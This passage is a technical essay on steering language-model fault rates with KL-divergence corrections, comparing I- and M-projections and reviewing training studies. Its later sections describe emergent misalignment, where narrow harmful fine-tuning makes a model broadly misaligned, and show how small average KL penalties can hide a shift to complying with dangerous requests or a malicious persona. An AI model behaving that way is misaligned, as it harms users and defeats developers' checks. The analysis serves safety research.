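| Correct citations | 8.0% | 2.0% | 18.0% | 72.0% | 10% | 26% |
| Correct dates | 3.1% | 2.4% | 6.9% | 87.6% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Correct citations again | 5.6% | 4.4% | 6.6% | 83.4% | 10% | 12.2% |
| Correct dates again | 4.6% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 85.5% | 9.1% | 10% |
| Limit | 4.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 84.9% | 10% | 10% |

The limit is the I-projection of the base model onto both constraints together. *Information Theory and Statistics*, a tutorial by Csiszar and Paul Shields, proves this for any number of constraints on averages, if some distribution satisfies them all. Let R be such a distribution. By the Pythagorean relation, each step reduces the divergence of R from the current model by the divergence of the new model from the previous one. The total reduction can't exceed R's divergence from the base model, so the steps shrink toward zero and the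 model converges to a distribution that meets every constraint.

If the requests conflict, the procedure never converges. For example, no model can have each of two faults in 10% of its responses and at least one of the two in 30%.

The corrections don't change the odds ratio between the two faults. In the base model, the odds of a wrong date are 4 to 1 in responses with a false citation and 1 to 4 in the others, so the odds ratio is 16. Each correction multiplies all the probabilities on the same side of a partition by the same factor, and these factors cancel out of the odds ratio. It is therefore still 16 at the limit, which determines the 4.9% of responses with both faults. The share of false-citation responses that also have a wrong date falls from 80% to 49%, so the corrections preserve the link between the faults only as measured by the odds ratio.

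### The M-projection links independent faults

For a single rate, both projections follow Jeffrey's rule. A developer who alternates between two M-projections therefore performs the same steps as in the table and also ends at the I-projection. She has to solve for both constraints together to get the M-projection onto them. This differs from the I-projection, with 6.8% of responses having both faults and the odds ratio rising from 16 to about 59.

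The effect is easier to judge when the two faults start out independent. Suppose each fault occurs in half of the responses, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%, and the developer again wants each fault to occur in 10% of responses.

| | Both faults | Only false citation | Only wrong date | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| I-projection | 1.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
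| M-projection | 3.4% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 83.4% |

Under the I-projection, the faults remain independent, since each occurs in 10% of responses and both occur in 1%. Under the M-projection, a response with a false citation has a 34% chance of also having a wrong date, although no constraint links the two faults. This violates Shore and Johnson's axiom of system independence, since correcting the faults one at a time would have left them independent.

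The M-projection divides the probability of responses with neither fault by 0.30, of those with one fault by 3.80, and of those with both by 7.30. The faults become connected because these divisors increase by equal amounts, 3.50 per fault. The faults would be independent only if the divisors increased by equal factors, as they do under the I-projection, where they are 0.31, 2.78 and 25. The M-projection reduces responses with both faults less than the I-projection does because KL(P‖Q) penalizes nearly eliminating anything the base model often wrote, and a quarter of its responses had both faults.

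Whether the correlation does harm depends on the faults. The same number of faults occurs in fewer responses, so 83.4% of responses have no faults instead of 81%, which helps a developer who discards every faulty response. But if the faults are dangerous together, such as a wrong drug dose and a false assurance that a doctor has checked it, the M-projection leaves more than three times as many of the worst cases. Either way, the developer should know that the method introduced the correlation.

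### Is order dependence a defect?

Philosophers encountered the problem as an objection to Jeffrey's rule. The rule can leave two people with different beliefs if they have the same experiences in a different order, though surely the order should not matter.

Wagner traces the worry to two assumptions. He accepts the first, that the same learning should lead to the same final beliefs in either order. He calls the second, that the same learning always produces the same new probabilities, "profoundly mistaken", because a new probability reflects the old evidence as well as the new. Rudolf Carnap had already made this point to Jeffrey in letters in the late 1950s.

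In the example, cutting wrong dates to 10% divides their odds by 9 if they start at 50%, but by about 3.2 if they start at 26%. If these were changes of belief, the first would need much stronger evidence than the second. Swapping the order of the target rates therefore isn't the same as swapping the order of the evidence.

Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that the input to Jeffrey's rule should be a factor by which the odds change. Updates in this form always commute, because multiplication does. Wagner showed that two updates commute if their factors are the same in both orders and, apart from special cases, only then. The factors have to apply to odds. Jeffrey first tried ratios of new to old probabilities, and in his own example, once Wagner had corrected the arithmetic, the intermediate "probabilities" added up to 441/437 instead of 1. Developers can make a similar mistake by setting each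 correction as a fraction of the current error rate. Starting from the correlated base model, halving the current rate of false citations and then that of wrong dates leaves them at 16.3% and 17.5% respectively. The reverse order swaps the figures.

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, apply the idea to other people's opinions. Someone who is 40% confident that a candidate will win reads a columnist who says 80%. Averaging the two gives 60%, but with averaging, the final beliefs can depend on which of several columns the person reads first. Multiplying the odds gives about 73% and never makes the result depend on reading order. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that it is the only method with this guarantee among those that meet four further conditions, such as treating the two opinions symmetrically. They also accept that order sometimes matters, as when a pundit takes offense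 at being consulted second and gives wild answers.

Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that, under Field's proposal, repeating the same experience would push a probability toward certainty, even if a second look at a cloth by candlelight revealed nothing new. Wagner thinks the objection led philosophers to neglect a valuable result, which doesn't depend on Field's view that the factor measures the force of a sensory stimulus.

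*Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* (Lange, 2000) defends Jeffrey's rule in its original form. Lange argues, in the summary given by *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (Cassell, 2019), that reversing the rule's inputs does not reverse the experiences behind them, so cases where the inputs fail to commute are not cases where the experiences fail to commute. Cassell replies that this defends the rule only by making its inputs defective, and that the rule either fails to commute its inputs or commutes the wrong kind of thing.

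Jonathan Weisberg had raised a different problem in 2009. How much an experience matters should depend on what else one believes. For example, a glimpse of green cloth should count for less if one suspects that the light is tinted. If a fixed factor represents each experience, the updates commute, but the factor can't vary with such background beliefs. Weisberg concluded that neither conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule can be both commutative and sensitive to background beliefs.

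For a developer, the dispute is about whether a request specifies a final rate or a multiplier. If it specifies a final rate, running the same correction a second time changes nothing, but a different correction made later may change the rate. Multipliers give the same result in any order, but they miss their target rates if the developer calculates each one separately. In the correlated example, dividing the odds of both faults by 9 leaves each at 3.8%. Accidentally running one correction twice divides that fault's odds by 81.

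The I-projection onto both constraints gives the multipliers that meet the targets. Dividing the odds of each fault by about 4.16, in either order, leaves both at exactly 10%. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1, this means subtracting 1.43 from the reward for each fault. But the developer can find these numbers only by considering the two requests together.

### Which model to measure from

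A developer who has already corrected false citations and now wants to correct wrong dates has two models to stay close to, the original and the latest. In the correlated example, the choice has these effects under the I-projection:

| Stay close to | Constraints in the new correction | False citations | Wrong dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Dates only | 26% | 10% |
| Latest model | Dates only | 5.5% | 10% |
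| Either model | Citations and dates | 10% | 10% |

When a new correction omits the earlier constraint, staying close to the original model brings back much of the old fault, while staying close to the latest model reduces that fault further than requested. If the new correction includes both constraints, both starting points lead to the same corrected model.

*Information Theory and Statistics* proves this last result in general. If the new constraints include all the old ones, I-projecting the original model gives the same result as I-projecting the latest one. This also holds if the developer keeps the same scores but changes the required averages, as long as the earlier correction didn't force any output's probability to zero. KL(Q‖P) is the only f-divergence with either property.

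The M-projection lacks both. In the example with two independent faults, suppose the developer has already cut false citations to 10% and now imposes both constraints. Then 1% of responses have both faults if she stays close to the latest model, compared with 3.4% if she stays close to the original. A developer who uses KL(P‖Q) therefore needs to record which model each correction started from, as well as the constraints.

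The equivalence under KL(Q‖P) also has limits. If the developer withdraws the request about citations, the latest model still reflects it, while a fresh correction of the original does not. The developer cannot reverse a ban from the latest model alone, because that model contains no information about how probable the banned outputs were. In reinforcement learning, resetting the reference to the latest model while keeping the old penalties applies those penalties twice. If the developer first trains with the 1.43 penalty for false citations, then resets the reference and trains with both penalties, false citations fall to 2.6% and wrong dates to 6.8%.

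Context constraints are another exception, because changing the required fault rate within A changes the scores. In the earlier example, the model cites a source in half of its responses. If the developer uses the I-projection to cut the fault rate within those responses from 50% to 10% in one step, the share of responses that cite a source falls to 40.9%. In two steps, with a stop at 25% and each step measured from the latest model, it falls to 44.9%. In forty steps of one percentage point, it falls only to 49.7%, since the loss at each small step is roughly proportional to the square of the step's size. The avoidance that troubled critics in the Judy Benjamin problem therefore almost disappears if the developer takes small steps and measures each from the latest model.

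Moving the reference can also make the model avoid citing sources without the fault rate revealing it. If the developer lowers the fault rate from 50% to 25% and later restores it to 50%, each change makes citations rarer, and the model ends up citing a source in 43.2% of its responses, down from 50%. If both changes were measured from the original model, restoring the rate would restore the model. The M-projection keeps the share of responses that cite a source at 50% in all these cases, as does an explicit constraint on how often the model cites.

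Adding up the sizes of successive corrections can also understate how far a model has moved in total. In the correlated example, correcting citations moves the model a KL(Q‖P) of 0.368 from the base model, and then correcting dates moves it 0.081 from the citation-corrected model. These add up to 0.449, but the final model is 0.547 from the base model. The I-projection onto both constraints is 0.467 from the base model, so one pass of separate corrections changed the model more than necessary and still missed a target.

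In most cases, then, the developer should keep the original model and a list of all requests still in force, and compute each new correction from those. Measuring from the latest model makes sense mainly when that model has gained something worth keeping, such as a new language, that no constraint on the list describes.

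## Training a network toward the target, and checking what else changed

The corrected models so far have been target distributions, which a developer can define exactly but often can't sample from quickly. She usually trains a network to imitate the target, and the network doesn't match it exactly. Let T be the distribution that the trained network produces, with P still the base model and Q the target. The divergence between Q and P defines the correction, while the divergence between T and Q measures how well the training worked, and the two can have different directions.

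### Fitting the target from either side

Supervised training takes example texts from Q and makes them more probable under the network. It maximizes the average of log T(x) under Q. This is the same as minimizing KL(Q‖T), because

KL(Q‖T) = (average of log Q under Q) − (average of log T under Q)

and training can't change the first term. Since Q is given and T is chosen, supervised training is an M-projection of the target onto the set of distributions that the network can represent. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works in the other direction. Its objective equals a constant minus β KL(T‖Q), where Q is the exponential tilt, so it is an I-projection onto the same set.

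A single correction can involve both projections. Suppose a developer generates responses from the base model, discards the faulty ones and trains on the rest. Her target is the I-projection of the base model onto the set of distributions that give faulty responses zero probability. Training on the remaining responses is then an M-projection of that target.

The direction of fitting would make no difference if the network could match the target Q exactly and training found the match. Suppose instead that training can reach only two models, and neither matches Q. Q gives right answers equally often in words and in digits, and gives a wrong answer one time in a thousand.

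| | Right, in words | Right, in digits | Wrong | KL(Q‖T) | KL(T‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target Q | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps both forms | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Nearly drops digits | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model that keeps both forms would score better under the supervised training objective, although it is wrong 200 times as often as the target. Under the reinforcement learning objective, the better score would go to the other model, which is accurate but has almost stopped using digits.

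The difference is extreme when the target bans an output by giving it zero probability. A network's probabilities are practically never exactly zero, so KL(T‖Q) is infinite for any such target. To minimize KL(T‖Q), a developer has to soften the target. Zhang and colleagues add one in a million to every token's target probability and rescale. Reinforcement learning with a finite reward softens the target automatically.

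### Correct proofs and varied proofs

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, compared the two directions of KL divergence using a seven-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The target was the base model conditioned on the proof being correct. They trained the model toward this target on about 10,000 problems, using a family of f-divergences that runs from KL(Q‖T) at α = 0 to KL(T‖Q) at α = 1. On 200 other problems, they measured how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of 256 attempts did.

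At α = 0.25, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other model in the comparison, and it did considerably better than the base model on single attempts. At α of 0.995 and above, it did about as well on single attempts as a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, was far ahead of the base model on single attempts, but the base model had overtaken it by the 16th attempt. GRPO made many problems easy but others unsolvable within 256 attempts. Training with α = 0.25 made only three problems unsolvable within that limit.

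Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the lost variety to the direction of the divergence, but the experiment doesn't quite isolate that cause. The GRPO runs that lost the most variety had no KL penalty, so their objective rated every model that always answers correctly as equally good. A GRPO run with a strong penalty made only three problems unsolvable. The run at α = 0.999 did lose hard problems, but by their own derivation, when α is that close to 1, the update rewards all correct proofs almost equally and so nearly ignores the target's proportions. They leave open whether the two directions have different optima here or only make training take different paths.

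A model that covers more of the target produces more varied output but tends to satisfy the constraint less strictly. This is harmless when a program rejects the bad proofs, but more worrying outside mathematics when nobody checks the output.

### One target, several trained models

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show how far a network can fall short of a minimal change. Their method, targeted negative training, sets the target at each token by deleting unwanted tokens and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. They used T5-base, an early language model with 220 million parameters, to write replies to online comments. An automatic classifier marked 8.2% of the replies as toxic. They then trained the model away from the marked words and compared its new replies with its old ones.

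The variants in the table differ in the divergence they use at flagged tokens and at all other tokens. For each method, the table gives a setting that removed at least three quarters of the toxicity. BLEU measures overlap with the old replies and is 100 for identical text.

| Training objective | Toxic replies | Identical to the old reply | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative likelihood, plus a reward for acceptable tokens | 1.8% | 2.1% | 13.6 |
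| Unlikelihood, plus the same reward | 1.7% | 20.4% | 37.1 |
| KL(T‖Q) everywhere | 1.4% | 35.1% | 56.0 |
| KL(T‖Q) at flagged tokens, KL(Q‖T) elsewhere | 1.0% | 39.6% | 60.2 |
| KL(Q‖T) everywhere | 1.9% | 40.1% | 61.1 |

The methods in the last three rows have the same target, so the differences in their results come from training. All three preserve much more than the two older penalties but still change most replies. The model always chose its most probable next token, and deleting some other token doesn't alter that choice. A network that matched its token targets perfectly would therefore have repeated about 92% of its replies word for word, while the best variant repeated 40%.

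The method did less well at removing invented facts from news summaries. An automatic check found such facts in about 21% of the old summaries. The paper's comparison of methods that removed three quarters of them includes only one variant, which replaces the exact divergence at unflagged tokens with ordinary likelihood training. This variant had a BLEU score of 49.2, slightly below the 50.3 for unlikelihood, but produced far fewer stray "??" marks. With a larger, one-billion-parameter model, targeted training preserved more of the old summaries only when invented facts were reduced by up to about half.

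### Training toward a rate

For rates and averages, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, define the target as the I-projection and offer two ways to approach it. One estimates the exponential tilt from a large sample of the base model's outputs and then minimizes KL(T‖Q). The other never computes the target. It minimizes

(average score under T − required average)² + λ KL(T‖P)

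The optimum of this formula is also a tilt of the base model, but a weaker one that doesn't quite meet the requirement. For example, if the developer wants to raise a rate from 50% to 80%, the optimum at λ = 0.1 has a rate of 74.6%. The gap shrinks to zero as λ does. But this method can handle hundreds of constraints at once, where the estimated tilt often doesn't exist because no reweighting of the sampled outputs meets every requirement.

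Their language experiment used Gemma-2-9B-IT to write children's stories about people in various professions. Only 18% of its stories about lawyers had a female lawyer. They required equal numbers of men and women for each profession and trained one LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, for all the professions. The penalty method left less than a third as much imbalance as the earlier method by Khalifa and colleagues, but it moved further from the base model.

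Of six professions left out of the training, four became more balanced and two became less balanced. The exact target wouldn't have changed any of them, because no constraint covered them, so all six changes, including the improvements, are side effects.

Rare behaviors are harder to correct. In a simulation where the task was to halve an outcome's frequency, training removed 80% to 90% of the error when the base rate was about 1%, but only about half when it was 0.1%. Each training step used 100 samples, so most steps contained no example of the rarer outcome.

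### Forgetting and the distance from the base model

Training can also damage skills unrelated to the correction. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. At equal performance on the new task, supervised training lowered the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks much more than reinforcement learning did, even though the reinforcement learning had no KL penalty.

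To look for the cause, the researchers ran a much smaller experiment. They first trained a simple network to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. Many labelings solve the even-odd task perfectly, and some differ much more from the original network's outputs than others.

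The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence on the new task with the base model first, KL(P‖T). A curve fitted to it had an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for the opposite direction, KL(T‖P), and 0.80 for total variation distance. No measure of the change in the network's weights exceeded 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL(P‖T) was 0.71.

Their theorem, which concerns the other direction, states that for a right-or-wrong reward and under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning converges to the perfect solution with the smallest KL(T‖P). So the theorem explains why KL(T‖P) stays small, while the data show that KL(P‖T) predicts forgetting slightly better. This mismatch matters little in the digit experiment, because answering "even" or "odd" correctly is an event constraint, and both directions lead to the same target under such constraints.

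When Shenfeld and colleagues computed the perfectly accurate labels closest to the base network and used that target for supervised training, the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised training had done badly in the other runs because its labels came from an arbitrary solution. Reinforcement learning samples from the current model and strengthens the correct answers, so each step aims at something like the current model conditioned on its answer being correct.

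This result and the loss of solutions under reinforcement learning in the proof experiment can both hold, because Shenfeld and colleagues tested other tasks, while Kruszewski and colleagues tested variety within the trained task. A model can keep its general knowledge while settling on one way to prove a theorem. If it had two equally common proofs and dropped one, KL(T‖P) on that problem would be only log 2, or about 0.69.

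### Two methods with opposite penalties

Two methods from September 2026 try to limit side effects without changing the base model's weights. They penalize divergence in opposite directions.

*Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (Kishore, 2026) adds a small trained module that adjusts the scores from which the base model computes its next-token probabilities. The penalty is KL(P‖T) on the answers in the training data. This direction penalizes corrections relatively lightly. Raising the right token from 0.1% to 90% gives a divergence of about 2.3, compared with 5.9 for KL(T‖P).

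On a 60-question exam, the module raised the number of correct answers from 7 to 32, while a LoRA adapter raised it to 50. On 200 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the model answered 125 correctly with the module, the same number as before, and 64 with LoRA.

The evidence that the KL penalty caused these results is weak. All 60 exam questions were in the training data. When Kishore made the penalty ten times weaker, the MMLU score didn't change and the exam score fell to 21, but that run also used a larger module and more training. Freezing the base weights can't be the whole explanation either, because LoRA also freezes them. In one small test, inserting a module at an early layer of the same frozen model reduced the MMLU score to 13%.

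Entesari and colleagues raise a reward without training any weights. For each prompt, their method searches for small vectors to add to the model's internal state just before it scores the next token. The penalty approximates KL(T‖P). For a small adjustment, the divergence at one token position is about half the variance of the score changes across candidate tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The penalty is therefore zero when every score changes by the same amount, as it should be, since the probabilities stay the same.

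On 100 prompts, their method reached an average reward of 9.60 with a measured divergence of 47.5 per response. Steering without a penalty reached 9.31 with a divergence of 162. They measured both divergences on prefixes from the base model. Under the chain rule, this measurement uses the token-level divergences of KL(T‖P) but weights them as in KL(P‖T), so it misses changes in which prefixes the steered model reaches.

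A divergence of 47.5 is "minimally invasive" only compared with larger ones. Generating 256 ordinary responses and keeping the best one gave a reward of 8.89. This procedure can't make any response more than 256 times as probable as before, so its KL(T‖P) is at most log 256, about 5.5. The stronger argument for steering is that it applies to one prompt at a time, so unlike a change to the weights, it can't affect the model's answer to the next user.

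### Why a local edit spreads

When no constraint applies to a prompt, all four notions of minimal change leave the base model's distribution for that prompt unchanged. A trained network's distribution may still change, because the same weights produce its answers to every prompt. Training controls only the average divergence over the prompts in the training data.

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues analyze the problem for models with numerical outputs trained by gradient descent on squared error. A linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ illustrates their argument. To raise the output for the input (1, 0) by 1, gradient descent raises w₁ by 1 and leaves w₂ unchanged. This also raises the output by 0.6 for the input (0.6, 0.8), which the developer never mentioned.

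Their theorem gives a lower bound for such side effects when a model trains on few examples and its weights move only a little:

spillover ≥ c ( γ · r / σ )²

Here spillover is half the average squared change in the outputs on another set of inputs, r is the size of the requested edit, σ is the largest response of the edited outputs to a unit change in the weights, and c is a constant. The important quantity is the overlap γ, which is the smallest response of the other outputs to a unit change in the weights along the directions in which the training examples push them. In the linear example, γ is 0.6.

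Keeping the weights close to their old values doesn't prevent side effects. In the example, gradient descent already makes the smallest weight change that reaches the target. Lowering w₂ by 0.75 as well would leave the output for (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, but the weights would then move by 1.25 instead of 1. Training makes this larger change only if the objective includes that input.

In experiments with small synthetic models, Awasthi and colleagues found that penalizing weight changes made the weights move less, but spillover remained large where the overlap was large. Outputs sometimes changed more for inputs further from the training examples than for nearby ones. The experiments didn't include language models or KL penalties, so the bound may explain what happens in those cases but doesn't prove it.

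### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of such spreading in language models is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues originally found that a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday question, as described in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025).

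Kaczér and colleagues tested ways to prevent this during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in four domains (code, law, medicine and security) and then asked it general questions. They also checked whether the model still learned the narrow behavior, which stood in for any unusual task a customer might want to teach it. The table averages their results over the four domains.

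| Protection during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| 5% extra data: the original model's answers to unrelated prompts | 1.9% | 14.5% | 36.6% |
| 5% extra data: selected good answers to unrelated prompts | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

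The KL penalty applied to the harmful training examples themselves, so it opposed the change the training was meant to produce. It prevented most of the broad misalignment but also about half of the narrow learning. On an artificial task that gave arithmetic symbols new meanings, ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while training with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty did not lower the score on questions in Faroese, which was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without.

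Mixing in the original model's answers to unrelated prompts amounts to penalizing KL(P‖T) on those prompts, though Kaczér and colleagues don't describe it that way. The model still learned the narrow task, as expected when the penalty applies to behavior that is supposed to stay the same. But it gave far more incoherent answers than it did with the penalty on the training data. A small sample of unrelated prompts is evidently enough to discourage a general change in the model's character, but not to prevent other unwanted changes.

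The selected answers did slightly better. Kaczér and colleagues selected examples that models with emergent misalignment predict much worse than the original model does, so the method requires knowing roughly what might go wrong. Each average comes from only four training runs, one per domain.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that a little further training without the penalty brings it back. Their explanation is that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one domain only. In the linear model, too, the edit that stayed local required the larger movement.

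### What a small average can hide

Even a penalty that covers every kind of prompt can hide a complete reversal on rare prompts, because it is an average. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with something dangerous. The base model complies with 0.1% of these prompts, and the trained model complies with 99%. KL(T‖P) on those prompts is about 6.8, which is very large for a choice between two options, but they add only about 0.0007 to the average over all prompts.

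A harmless change can produce a larger average divergence than the one that made a safe model dangerous. If the base model begins 50% of its responses to each prompt with a greeting and the trained model begins 52% with one, the divergence is 0.0008 on every prompt, and so also on average. A developer might accept this change because it is barely noticeable.

Reversing the direction of the divergence doesn't help, because KL(P‖T) is about 4.6 on the dangerous prompts but only 0.0005 on average. Random testing doesn't help much either, since a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no dangerous ones. The developer has to collect dangerous prompts deliberately and measure their divergence separately, which she can do only for dangers she has thought of.

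The same thing happens with rare outputs to a common prompt. Suppose the base model does something harmful in one response in a million, and the developer allows a KL(T‖P) of up to 0.1 per response. The harmful behavior could then rise to 1.2% of responses. To keep it from becoming more than ten times as common, she would need a limit of about 0.000014. Divergences look smaller when measured per token. In the story experiment, the model moved by less than 0.01 per token but by up to 1.7 per story, measured as the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

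### How much safety closeness provides

Shenfeld and colleagues recommend judging training methods partly by how little they move a model in KL divergence, and their data support this as a way to preserve general skills. Extending the recommendation to safety goes beyond those data. The argument for doing so is that if people have tested and used the base model for a long time, a model close to it should share its good behavior.

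The argument is exactly right only for outputs that the base model never produces, because a finite KL(T‖P) means that the trained model never produces them either. But language models give some probability to nearly every output, and emergent misalignment suggests that the harmful behavior is already in the base model. Kaczér and colleagues describe the narrow training as reactivating dormant capabilities.

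Suppose one base-model response in a million comes from a consistently malicious persona. A trained model that always adopted this persona would be the base model conditioned on it, and its KL(T‖P) would be log 1,000,000, or about 13.8. That is less than 0.03 per token over a 500-token response. The total is also smaller than the 47.5 that Entesari and colleagues measured for their steering method.

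The opposite penalty would catch this case, because KL(P‖T) is infinite if the model abandons all of its ordinary responses. But it would miss a milder change, in which the model behaves like the base model 99% of the time and does something entirely new the other 1%, because KL(P‖T) is then only about 0.01. A developer could penalize both directions at once, but the budget calculation for rare outputs would still apply, because a harmful behavior that rises from one in a million to 1% adds little to either penalty.

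A limit on the ratio T(x)/P(x) for every output and every prompt also limits how much more common any harmful behavior can become. If no output becomes more than twice as probable, no harmful behavior does either. Conditioning guarantees such a limit, which is 4/3 in the running example. Discarding faulty responses from the base model preserves the guarantee even if the filter makes mistakes. If the filter accepts three in four responses to a prompt, no response to that prompt becomes more than 4/3 times as probable. A network trained to imitate the filtered responses is faster to use, but the limit is no longer guaranteed.
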